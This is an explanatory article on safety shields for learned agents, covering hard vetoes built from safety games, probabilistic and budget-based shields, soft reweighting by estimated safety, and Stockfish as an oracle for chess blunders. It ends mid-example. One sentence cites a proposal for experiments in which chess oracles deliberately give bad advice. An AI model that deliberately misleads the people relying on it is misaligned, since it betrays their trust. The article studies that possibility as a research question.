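# Safety shields for learned move-selection policies: hard vetoes, soft reweighting and oracle guidance

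## What is a shield, and what is an oracle?

A shield sits between a learned agent and its environment and blocks, replaces or reweights the agent's moves to keep it out of danger. The agent may fly a drone, drive a car or play chess. The shield needs a way to judge which moves are dangerous. An oracle is a trusted source of such judgements, but consulting it takes a lot of time or computation. Chess is convenient for studying both shields and oracles because mistakes are frequent, measurable and harmless.

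A chess program can learn by copying the games of strong players. In each position, it plays the move it predicts a strong player would choose, and most of its moves look sensible. But once in a game, it may leave its queen where the opponent can take it for nothing, which all but loses the game. In *Oracle-Guided Soft Shielding for Safe Move Prediction in Chess*, Rajendran, Arnez and colleagues (2026) give this kind of oversight as a reason for adding a shield to an imitating program. According to *Deep Pepper* (2018), some of the first machine-learning chess engines imitated grandmasters and failed because they lacked negative examples of sacrificing major pieces. Grandmasters give up a queen only when doing so helps them, so their games contain hardly any queen sacrifices that fail.

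### How an agent learns to move

A *state* is the situation the agent has to act in. In chess, this is roughly the position on the board and the side to move. A *move* (most papers write "action") is one of the options open to the agent in that state. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that assigns a probability to each move available in the current state. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after a move, for instance 1 for delivering checkmate and 0 otherwise.

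The Markov decision process is the standard model that ties these together. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function assigns to each state and action a probability distribution over next states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Chess fits this model if the opponent counts as part of the environment. The agent moves, the opponent replies, and the position after the reply is the next state. The fit is imperfect because a position that occurs three times makes a draw, which a program that is given only the current board cannot detect. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had to work around this limitation in the chess networks they describe in *Amortized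 Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*.

In *reinforcement learning* the agent finds a policy by trial and error. At each step t it observes the state, makes a move and receives a reward r_t. It tries to maximize its expected return, where the return is the sum of all γ^t r_t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent has to divide its moves between exploitation, which means using the best it knows, and exploration, which means trying other moves to find out what they do. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, learned this way by playing against itself. The method usually takes many games, and exploration is risky because the agent may make a harmful move before it has learned what the move does.

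*Imitation learning* replaces trial and error with demonstrations from an expert. Each demonstration pairs a state with the move the expert made there, and the agent trains on these pairs as on any labelled data. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, minimises −log π(a*|s), where π is the policy, s the state and a* the expert's move. The loss is small when the policy gives the expert's move a high probability. In one experiment, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind used behaviour cloning to train a network to imitate the chess engine Stockfish, and the network chose the engine's preferred move in 56.7% of test positions.

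That formula helps explain the lost queen. Suppose the policy gives the expert's move a probability of 0.6. The loss is the same whether the other 0.4 goes to a move that is nearly as good or to one that loses the queen. Critical positions also count no more than quiet ones, so errors confined to rare positions barely change the average. Similarly, *Otter* (2026), a model of human play, systematically underpredicts blunders because they are infrequent and carry little weight in the loss. Training on bad moves as well as good ones seems to help. Ruoss and colleagues trained a cloning network and a network that predicts the value of any legal move on equal amounts of data, and the value-predicting network finished about 250 points higher on the Elo scale of playing strength. They suspect that cloning does worse largely because it trains only on the expert's own choices.

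How badly an imitator plays depends on its data and its size. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), a policy cloned from games on the chess server Lichess, with no knowledge of the rules, lost an average of 4 pawns a move in endgame positions, against 12.3 for random play. The scoring counted a forced mate as minus 100 pawns, so the paper suggests, as a crude reading, that the policy allowed a forced mate on about 4% of its moves. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues, a value predictor trained on Stockfish's judgements, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. One of three explanations they consider is that the network occasionally makes a tactical mistake, which programs punish more severely than people do.

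Imitation also suffers from *distribution shift*. The demonstrations cover the states that the expert reaches, but the agent's own moves can lead to other states. One small error takes it to a position the expert would have avoided, where its training offers less guidance and another error is more likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) traces the problem to the common assumption in statistical learning that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. That assumption fails here because the agent's earlier moves determine what it sees later.

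If the policy errs with probability ε in each state and the task lasts H steps, the expected loss of reward can grow as εH² in the worst case, according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020). The growth is quadratic because the agent cannot recover after a mistake. With an error rate of 1% and a game of 40 moves, εH² is 16. If each mistake lost one unit of reward and had no later effects, the expected loss would be only 40 × 0.01, or 0.4. To address this, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the learner acts and the expert then labels the states the learner visited. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) credits DAgger with reducing the growth from quadratic to linear in H. That improvement needs assumptions about the task, since the 2020 paper proves that in the worst case even a learner free to query the expert cannot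 avoid quadratic growth.

Almost every new chess game reaches positions that no training set contains. Good networks cope with many of these, but they have more trouble with kinds of positions that their teacher's play seldom produces. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) describes this problem in the strongest network that picks its moves without searching ahead. The network trained on games played by a search program, but it reaches a different spread of positions when it plays alone. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski trained it further by reinforcement learning in games against itself, and its accuracy on a suite of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%.

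### Where a shield stands

Better training makes serious errors rarer but does not rule out any particular one. A shield leaves the training unchanged and intervenes when the agent chooses a move. Alshiekh and colleagues described two places to put it. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of permitted moves each turn, and the agent picks from the list. A shield placed after the agent checks the chosen move and corrects it if it is unsafe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) calls these a pre-shield and a post-shield. A pre-shield leaves the final decision with the agent but works only with a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden moves, as several common ones do. A post-shield is easier to attach because it simply overwrites the agent's output.

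How the shield treats a dangerous move is a separate choice. For example, in an invented position with three possible moves, the base policy (the policy before the shield acts) assigns a high probability to a pawn capture that loses the queen.

| Move | Base policy | After blocking | After replacing | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Knight move | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
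| Castling | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Blocking removes the capture and scales up the probabilities of the other moves in proportion. Replacing lets the agent choose first and, if it chooses the capture, substitutes a fixed move, here castling. Reweighting multiplies each move's probability by an estimate of the chance that the move is safe (0.1, 0.9 and 0.95 in this example) and rescales the results to add up to one. A shield that blocks or replaces is a *hard shield*, which gives the forbidden move zero probability. A shield that reweights is a *soft shield*, and under it the agent still loses its queen one time in ten. Whether that is a defect depends on how much one trusts the estimate, because the capture could be a winning sacrifice, which the soft shield keeps available.

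A more familiar way to discourage bad moves is to penalise them in the reward. The agent learns from a penalty only by making the unsafe move, receiving the negative reward and adjusting its policy, usually over many repetitions. Könighofer and colleagues point out that even training doesn't guarantee that the agent will never choose an unsafe move. They compared the two approaches on a simulated delivery drone that had to avoid buildings and a second drone. Every run penalised collisions during training, and some runs added a hard shield, computed in advance from a model of the drone's world. The agent without a shield eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but it collided while learning. The shielded agent never collided and learned in a fraction of the time. Its safety depended on the model being correct, because a shield doesn't protect against dangers that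 its model omits.

### Oracles, Stockfish and centipawns

For the drone, an exact calculation determined what was dangerous. An oracle can also be a human expert, or a program that is too slow or needs too much computing power to run all the time. In chess, the oracle is usually Stockfish, an open-source engine and one of the strongest players. It searches possible continuations and scores the resulting positions.

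Stockfish gives its scores in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 means that a side has an advantage equivalent to one pawn. A move's centipawn loss is the difference between the score of the best available move and that of the move played. Stockfish can be wrong, but an article on Lichess treats its blunder labels as reliable in practice.

The threshold for a blunder is a matter of convention. Rajendran and colleagues define it as a drop of 100 centipawns. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), another chess study with Stockfish as its oracle, uses 400 and states that no clearly defined threshold exists. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) defines a blunder as a move that lowers the player's probability of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Centipawn and probability thresholds can classify the same move differently. Lichess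 converts a score into a winning percentage with the formula 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)). By that formula, a drop of 100 centipawns lowers the winning percentage by about 9 points from a level position, but by only about 1 point when the player is ten pawns ahead. A centipawn threshold therefore counts many moves as blunders even though they hardly affect the result.

Oracles take a lot of computing time, so it matters when the agent's designer consults one. To build their training set, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish evaluate 15.3 billion moves at 50 milliseconds each, which they estimate would take 8,864 days without parallel machines. In play, the same oracle needed about 1.5 seconds per position, compared with 0.06 seconds for their largest network.

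An oracle consulted during play judges the actual position, but each consultation takes resources. In chess, it is also unclear why the oracle shouldn't just play the game itself. Ruoss and colleagues consulted Stockfish only in a narrow case. When their network rated all of its top five moves above a 99% chance of winning, they checked the rating with Stockfish and, if it was confirmed, played Stockfish's move, because the network tended to play indecisively in won positions. The alternative is to consult the oracle only in training. The oracle labels a large number of moves as safe or unsafe, a *risk model* learns to predict the labels, and only the risk model is used during play. Rajendran and colleagues built their chess system this way because a resource-intensive oracle is impractical at run time in many real settings. However, the risk model is itself a learned predictor, so it can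 be wrong where Stockfish would have been right, and distribution shift can affect it as it affects the policy.

In AI safety, "oracle" can also mean a very capable AI that can only send and receive messages. *Chess as a testing grounds for the oracle approach to AI safety* (Miller, 2021) uses the word this way and proposes experiments in which some chess oracles deliberately give bad advice. In the shielding literature, an oracle is instead a source of judgements that the designer has already decided to trust.

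### Two meanings of "safe"

In work that grew out of formal verification, an agent is safe if it never enters a forbidden state, so a single violation makes the whole run unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues paraphrase such a requirement as "something bad should never happen", and their examples include a water tank whose level must not fall below one litre. The shield must also keep the agent out of every state from which a forbidden one is unavoidable, just as a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge.

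In the chess work, safety means avoiding moves that a trusted judge rates as serious errors. It is a property of single moves, and the natural measure is the share of the agent's moves that were blunders. A player can be safe by this standard and still lose. Eight moves that each give away 60 centipawns add up to almost five pawns, but none of them crosses the 100-centipawn threshold. The closest chess equivalent of a forbidden state would be checkmate against the agent, but to guarantee against that, the shield would have to follow every line of play to its end, and chess has far too many lines.

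## How does a hard shield work, and what does it guarantee?

In a world simpler than chess, a shield can check every line of play to its end. The designer describes the world with a manageable number of states and works out in advance which ones the agent must avoid. Alshiekh and colleagues published the standard construction in 2017. It takes a statement of what must never happen and a rough model of how the world can respond to the agent's moves, and turns them into a game that the agent must not lose.

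### From a specification to a game

The designer writes the statement in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G p means p holds at every step, and X p means p holds at the next step. The running example is a 100-litre hot water tank. Every second the agent sets the inlet valve to open or closed. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

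The requirements on the water level are G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). The rule for closing the valve is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)), which means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for two more steps. A matching formula covers opening.

All of these are *safety specifications*, meaning that any violation can be detected after finitely many steps and cannot be repaired later. "The tank is eventually full" is not a safety specification, because the agent might always fulfil it later. A standard algorithm translates a safety specification into a *safety automaton*, a small machine that processes a run step by step and keeps just enough information to detect a violation. For the valve rule, that information is the current setting and how recently it changed.

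The model of the world is an *abstraction*, a coarse description with finitely many states. For the tank, it covers the water level and the possible rates of flow. It omits the heater's energy use, even though the agent's task is to save energy, because energy use doesn't affect overflow. The abstraction needs no probabilities, but it must include everything that can happen. In another experiment, the agent drove a simulated car around a block, and the shield needed only the side on which the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. Computing that shield took two seconds.

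The construction then combines the automaton and the abstraction into a *safety game* between the agent and its environment. Each state of the game pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the abstraction. In every round, the environment picks an outcome that the abstraction allows, and the agent picks a move. The agent wins if the play never reaches a violation. The game has no probabilities, so the environment may pick the worst outcome every time, however unlikely that is in reality.

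The *winning region* is the set of game states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. An algorithm finds it by working backwards from the violating states, which it marks as dangerous. It then marks every state in which, whichever move the agent makes, the environment's reply can lead to a dangerous state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the winning region. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a drone in a south-westerly wind. In one cell beside a building, the drone can fly north or east, but in both cases the wind can push it into the building, so the algorithm marks the cell as dangerous. Later passes mark cells that are two and three steps from a crash. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the game.

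The shield's rule follows directly. In each state, it permits the moves that keep the game in the winning region and forbids all others.

For the water tank, the game has 602 states, most of them winning. The resulting shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93. An open valve stays open for at least three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in and possibly none flows out, so the tank could reach 100 and break the rule if it started at 94 or higher. The shield therefore steps in several seconds before any overflow, when a simple water-level alarm would not yet have gone off. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds in which up to 3 litres can drain away, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. The shield has to allow for every outcome that the abstraction includes, so it may block a move that would have done no harm because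 the inflow was slower than the maximum.

### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of these shields. The first, *correctness*, means that the shielded agent never violates the specification and always has at least one permitted move. The proof is by induction, starting from a state in the winning region. From any state in the region, whatever the environment does, at least one move keeps the game in the region, since otherwise the backward search would have marked the state as dangerous. The shield permits only such moves, so the game never leaves the region. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among the permitted moves, so it covers untrained networks as well as trained ones. If the game starts outside the winning region, no shield exists, and Könighofer and colleagues advise relaxing the safety requirements where possible.

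The second property, *minimal interference*, means that the shield forbids a move only if there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which the move leads to a violation with positive probability whatever the agent does later. The shield is maximally permissive in the sense that allowing any forbidden move would make it unsafe in at least one such environment.

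The two properties require different things of the abstraction. For correctness, it must be complete, meaning that it includes everything the real environment can do. Suppose a fault in the mains sends 5 litres a second into the tank, which the abstraction excludes. The shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction, so the construction counts any excluded event as a win for the agent. No move can lose the game after that, so the shield allows every move from then on.

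Minimal interference holds for any complete abstraction, but the guarantee is weak if the abstraction is crude. Suppose the inlet never delivers more than 1.5 litres a second. Opening the valve at level 94 would then be harmless, since the level could rise only to 98.5, but the shield forbids it because the abstraction allows for 2 litres. A designer who is unsure about the environment can stay safe by assuming the worst, but the agent then loses some moves it could have made safely.

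Minimal interference concerns which moves the shield forbids, not what happens when the agent chooses one of them. The basic post-shield substitutes a fixed safe move. In a less intrusive version, the agent submits a ranking of moves, which may be incomplete, and the shield plays the first safe one. The shield picks a safe move from outside the ranking only if every ranked move is unsafe. In the invented chess position with the losing queen capture, the agent would rank the capture first, then the knight move, then castling. The shield with a fixed replacement castled, but with the ranking it would play the knight move, the agent's second choice. Both versions give the same safety guarantee, because the move played is always in the safe set. The ranking also affects how fast the agent learns.

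### Shields for a world with chance

Worst-case reasoning fails when no move is free of risk. A drone can't rule out that another aircraft will swerve into it or that a sensor will break. If the abstraction includes such events, the agent may have no winning strategy. Even when riskless moves exist, there may be very few. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Markov decision processes), Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested shields on an agent in a slippery corridor with a pit. The worst-case shield, which they call the classical shield, permitted only 2% of the choices of an agent that pursued reward and ignored safety.

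The alternative is to accept a small probability of disaster, which requires a model with actual probabilities. From such a model, a program called a model checker can compute the risk of each move. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, used these risks to define the *δ-shield*. Let risk(s, a) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent plays move a in state s and plays as safely as possible afterwards. Let best(s) be the lowest such risk among the moves available in s. The δ-shield permits a if

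δ · risk(s, a) ≤ best(s),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the shield permits moves that are at most twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest move has a risk of 1%, a move with a risk of 2% passes and one with 3% doesn't. A larger δ makes the shield stricter: δ = 1 leaves only the safest moves, and δ = 0 forbids nothing.

Because the test is relative, at least one move always passes, even when every move is dangerous. However, if the safest move has no risk, any positive δ rules out every risky move. Heck and colleagues found that this made the δ-shield behave exactly like the classical shield on their benchmarks, so they also tested an additive variant.

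Jansen and colleagues tried the δ-shield on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase them. The player gained 10 points for each dot and lost 1 for each step. The game ended when the player collected all the dots, which gained 500 points, or was caught, which lost 500. The researchers first learned how the ghosts behave by observing them in small mazes. They then built a model that contained the positions of the player and the ghosts but left out the dots, which don't affect safety. For one classic maze, this reduced the number of states from about 10^50 to about 10^12. That was still too many to analyse at once, so they limited the model checker to ten steps ahead and analysed each ghost separately. The analysis of the largest maze took about five and a half hours on one processor core. The results below are averages over the 300 games of training.

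| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

The shield improved the score in every maze, but its safety results are less impressive. Every game the player didn't win ended with a ghost catching it, so the shielded player was caught in 16% of games with one ghost, 93% with three and all of them with four. It presumably scored higher in the largest maze because it survived longer and ate more dots before being caught. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step horizon is too short to keep several ghosts from encircling the player. They also loosened the shield whenever the player stopped making progress, which may account for some of the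 captures.

In a second experiment, a forklift had to collect packages in a warehouse without colliding with other units. Shielding its decisions at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%.

A longer horizon would help against encirclement, but errors in the approximate ghost model would accumulate over more steps. Könighofer and colleagues add that an event with a tiny probability at each step will almost certainly happen given unlimited time. A probabilistic shield with an infinite horizon can therefore become almost as conservative as a classical one.

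### How small risks add up

Even with a perfect model and a long horizon, a limit on each move's risk doesn't limit the total risk. If every move carries an independent 2% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 40 moves is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. To keep the total at 2%, the limit for each move would have to be about 0.05%. A limit that strict would also stop an agent from taking a single 1% risk in an otherwise harmless game.

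The δ-shield has this weakness because risk(s, a) assumes that the agent plays as safely as possible after the move, which the shield does not require. In a small example from Heck and colleagues, the last of three steps carries an unavoidable 10% chance of disaster. In each of the first two steps, the agent can choose a harmless move or one that adds an immediate 10% chance. The lowest achievable risk at both steps is 10%, and the risky move raises it to 19%, so a δ-shield with δ = 0.5 permits the risky move both times. An agent that takes both risks has a 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%, chance of disaster.

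Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a sequence of bad choices could violate the specification with high probability. They considered having the shield assume the worst possible play after each move instead of the best. That would give a real guarantee, but it might leave some states with no permitted move and restrict the agent too much.

A thought experiment by Könighofer and colleagues illustrates another remedy, which is to have the shield keep a record of past moves. At each of four steps, an agent chooses between move A, which is harmless, and move B, which leads to disaster with probability 10%. The total risk must not exceed 10%, so the agent can play B at most once. One possible shield permits B whenever the risk from that step on would stay within the limit if the agent played only A afterward. This shield permits B at every step, so an agent that always plays B fails with probability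 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. Another shield enforces the limit by permitting B only if the agent hasn't played it before, which requires a record of past moves. The classical shield and the δ-shield don't need such a record for a plain "never enter these states" requirement.

### The 2026 impossibility theorem

In May 2026 Heck and colleagues proved that a shield for probabilistic safety cannot, in general, be both safe and maximally permissive, even with a complete record of the past. In their framework, a shield receives the history of the run and the agent's current choice, which may be a probability distribution over moves. It returns that choice or a replacement. The shield is *safe* if every policy, once shielded, reaches a bad state with probability at most ν, a limit set by the designer. It is *maximally permissive* if it leaves unchanged every policy that already respects the limit.

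The classical shield has both properties when ν = 0. For every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield has both.

The proof uses an example in which the probability of disaster may not exceed 50%. A fair coin sends the agent left or right, and on each side it can make a harmless move or a fatal one. A policy that plays the fatal move only on the left, or only on the right, ends in disaster half the time, which is within the limit. A policy that plays it on both sides always ends in disaster.

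Suppose the coin lands left and the agent chooses the fatal move. The policy could be either the left-only one or the reckless one, since they differ only on the right, where this run will never go. A maximally permissive shield must let the move through because the policy may be the left-only one. By the same reasoning, it must let the fatal move through on the right. It then never interferes with the reckless policy, so it isn't safe. The proof covers other limits by adjusting the probabilities at the start.

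Total risk depends on everything the agent might have done, but the shield observes only one run, so it has to assume something about the branches it doesn't see. Heck and colleagues' *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent plays as safely as possible in those branches. It allows every safe policy, but in the coin example it also allows the reckless one. Their *pessimistic* shield assumes the most dangerous play instead. It is always safe, but it forbids the fatal move on both sides, and in their experiments it was about as restrictive as the classical shield.

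What they call a *saturated* shield lies between these. It is safe, but permitting any further policy would make it unsafe. The coin example has several, including one that permits the fatal move only on the left and another that permits it only on the right. The safety requirement favours neither. To approach a saturated shield in practice, Heck and colleagues start from the classical shield and go through a log of the agent's choices, adding each one only if the total risk stays within the limit under the worst policy that the enlarged shield would permit. The order of the log matters, because an early addition can leave too little of the risk limit for a more useful choice later.

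On a power-management task with a risk limit of 1%, an unshielded agent that ignored safety reached a bad state with probability 47.9%. The additive δ-shield, at the setting tested, permitted all of this agent's choices and so left the risk unchanged. The classical shield brought the risk to zero and permitted 77.1% of the choices. The shield built from the log permitted slightly more, 79.2%, at a risk of 1.0%. Its gain over the classical shield was much larger in a drone-delivery task with a limit of 20%, where the share of permitted choices rose from 20.7% to 65.6%.

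### Making the agent declare its risk

The impossibility proof assumes that the shield has no information about the agent's plans for the other branches. A different kind of shield requires the agent to request, before the outcome of a move is known, the amount of risk it may take after each possible outcome.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea for environments whose safety-relevant probabilities are known. They attach to each state a *safety level*, the highest probability of disaster that the agent may still incur from there. At the start, this level equals the overall limit p. Whenever the agent chooses a move, it also assigns a level to every possible next state. The average of these levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current level. No state's level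 may be lower than the lowest risk achievable from that state, so the agent can't justify a higher level for one state by assigning an impossibly low level to another.

These conditions bound the total risk. An unsafe state always has a budget of 1, because the failure has already happened there. The average budget never rises above p, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state can't exceed p.

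In the coin example, the budget at the start is 0.5. To play the fatal move only on the left, an agent declares a budget of 1 for the left and 0 for the right. The average is 0.5, so the shield accepts the plan. The right-only plan passes in the same way. The reckless plan needs a budget of 1 on both sides, so its average exceeds 0.5 and the shield rejects it before the coin lands. An agent can also declare 0.5 for each side and then play the fatal move with probability up to 0.5 on whichever side comes up.

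Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall prove that any policy learned under this shield respects the limit, provided it depends only on the current state and budget. They also prove that the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best safe policy without it. This second result requires the exact lowest achievable risk in each state. In practice they compute a slightly higher value. If some policy stays strictly below the limit, the loss of reward approaches zero as the computed value approaches the true one.

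In six simulated environments with limits from 0.1% to 5%, a shielded agent using PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, stayed within the limit during and after training. In four grid worlds, it reached the maximum reward of 1 or came close. It usually learned somewhat more slowly than PPO without a shield, and much more slowly in two worlds where the direct route was too risky and the agent had to find a bridge or a detour around lava. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, two algorithms that build the safety constraint into training, seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward in every environment.

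One of the six environments was a version of Pacman with a single ghost and a 1% limit on the chance of being caught in a game of up to 1,000 steps. In the smallest PAC-MAN maze of Jansen and colleagues, a single ghost caught the shielded player in 16% of games. The two versions differ too much to compare these figures directly, but the budget shield, unlike the δ-shield, enforces a limit on the risk over the whole game.

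Few designers know the true probabilities, though. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, June 2026) estimates them from samples and replaces each one with an interval that contains the true value with high confidence. The shield then computes the average budget with the least favourable probabilities that the intervals allow. The paper proves that this shield is *sound*, meaning that every policy that complies with it is safe under all the probabilities in the intervals. It also proves that the shield is *optimal*, meaning that for every policy that is safe in this sense, there is a compliant one that earns at least as much reward, apart from a small error that disappears when the lowest achievable risks are exact. The shield may exclude a policy that is safe only under the true probabilities until more data narrows the intervals.

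Soundness and optimality together are consistent with the theorem published a month earlier, because the two papers mean different things by letting a policy through. Heck and colleagues require a permissive shield to leave the policy unchanged while seeing only the past and the current choice. *Robust Shielding* requires only that some declaration of budgets exists under which an agent could behave in the same way, or at least earn as much reward. Its shield restricts distributions over pairs, each consisting of a move and a set of budgets. Whether it accepts the fatal move on the left therefore depends on the budget the agent assigned to the left beforehand. The shield in the impossibility proof lacks this information. The agent now has to choose good budgets as well as good moves, and Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues used a heuristic for this in their experiments.

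Budget shields also combine features of hard and soft shields. A risky move can keep a positive probability, as it would under a soft shield, but the limit on total risk is hard, and the agent's preferences cannot override it.

*Robust Shielding* compared this shield with one that treated the estimated probabilities as exact. The tasks were two variants each of media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each pair of state and move. With small and moderate samples, the shield based on exact estimates often broke the safety limit while earning a high reward. The robust shield stayed within the limit but earned less when data was scarce, and it came close to the shield with known probabilities as the samples grew. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

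Each safety figure comes from only 15 test games, averaged over three training runs, which is too few to confirm a low failure rate directly. The assurance of safety therefore comes mainly from the proof. Because no number of samples can show that an event never happens, the proof requires the designer either to know which transitions are possible or to assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists.

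## How does a soft shield change the choice of move?

The hard shields described so far need a model of the environment, or at least enough samples to put intervals around its probabilities. Often a designer has only an estimate of how likely each move is to go wrong. A hard shield can use these estimates only by forbidding every move whose risk exceeds a set limit. A soft shield instead reweights every move by a factor that shrinks as the move's risk grows, and soft shields differ in how fast this factor shrinks.

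An invented position with five moves is enough to compare the main rules. The base policy gives moves A to E the probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Their estimated risks are 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.02. The policy therefore gives the riskiest move, A, the highest probability and the safest move, E, the lowest. An agent that follows this policy has an expected risk of 0.351, the average of the five risks weighted by the probabilities.

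### Conditioning on safety

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use each move's probability of being safe as the factor. Write P(safe | s, a) for the probability that move a is safe in state s, which is one minus its risk. The shielded policy π⁺ is

π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s),

where P_π(safe | s) is the average safety of the base policy π, that is, the sum of π(a|s) · P(safe | s, a) over all moves. In the example this average is 0.649. Move A has a safety of 0.40, so its new probability is 0.40 × 0.40 / 0.649, or 0.247. Moves that are safer than average gain probability and the others lose it. Move D, with a safety of 0.65, stays almost exactly where it was.

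The formula is Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent met this position 1,000 times and followed the base policy. It would play A 400 times, and 160 of those moves would turn out safe. So would 240 of its 300 B moves, 135 of its 150 C moves, 65 of its 100 D moves and 49 of its 50 E moves. Move A accounts for 160 of these 649 safe moves, or 24.7%. The shielded policy is thus the base policy's distribution over moves, given that the move was safe. But nobody knows when a move is chosen whether it will turn out safe, and A is still 60% likely to go wrong when the shielded agent plays it. Conditioning therefore lowers the expected risk only to 0.279.

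A hard shield is the special case in which every P(safe | s, a) is 0 or 1. The formula then gives the same distribution as blocking. Yang and colleagues point out that many hard shields reach this distribution by making the agent draw moves from its policy until one passes, which is very inefficient. In the example, a veto on every move with a risk above 0.3 rounds the safety of A and D down to 0 and that of B, C and E up to 1. The permitted moves held half of the base policy's probability, so the probability of each one doubles. The expected risk falls to 0.152.

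### Why conditioning never lowers the estimated safety

Write q(a) for the safety of move a and μ for its average under the base policy. After conditioning, the average safety is

Σ π⁺(a) q(a) = Σ π(a) q(a)² / μ.

Subtracting the old average μ gives the gain:

(Σ π(a) q(a)² − μ²) / μ = Var(q) / μ.

The numerator is the variance of safety across the base policy's moves. A variance cannot be negative, so the shielded policy is never less safe than the base policy. Yang and colleagues prove this with Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of convex functions. The formula also gives the size of the gain, which in the example is 0.0466 / 0.649 = 0.072, the drop from 0.351 to 0.279.

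The gain is zero when all the moves that the base policy might play are equally safe. Conditioning leaves the policy unchanged whether every move carries a 1% risk or a 90% risk, because it responds only to differences in safety between moves and not to the danger of the position as a whole. The shield has to compute μ anyway, so a designer could use a low μ as an alarm.

Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to several agents, each with its own shield. They distinguish a joint policy that is at least as safe as another in every state from one that is strictly safer in some state. They state that shielding makes a joint policy strictly safer whenever some agent's base policy violates its shield. By the variance formula, this also requires that the agent's moves differ in safety. Chatterji and Acar also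 stress that the guarantee holds only in expectation, so an agent may still draw a dangerous move at any given step.

The guarantee is also weak when the base policy is confident. Suppose it gives 99% to a move with a 90% risk and 1% to a harmless one. Conditioning leaves the dangerous move at about 91%. If the base policy gives the harmless move zero probability, reweighting leaves it at zero.

The proof also applies only to estimated safety. Suppose move A has an estimated risk of 0.60 but is actually a sound sacrifice with a true risk of 0.05. The base policy's true expected risk is then 0.131. Conditioning on the mistaken estimate shifts probability away from A and raises the true expected risk to 0.144.

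### From sensor readings to probabilities

Yang and colleagues calculate the safety of each move with a program in ProbLog, a language that combines logical rules with probabilities. AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), an article by Yang for a wider audience, works through an example. A self-driving car approaches a red light with another vehicle to its right. A neural network takes the camera image and outputs a policy over five moves. A second set of networks serves as sensors and estimates the probability of an obstacle in front (0.8), on the left (0.2) and on the right (0.5), with the red light counted as an obstacle.

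The safety knowledge consists of three rules. Under the first, a car that accelerates with an obstacle in front of it crashes with probability 0.9. Under the other two, one for each side, a car that turns to a side with an obstacle crashes with probability 0.4. The car is safe if it doesn't crash.

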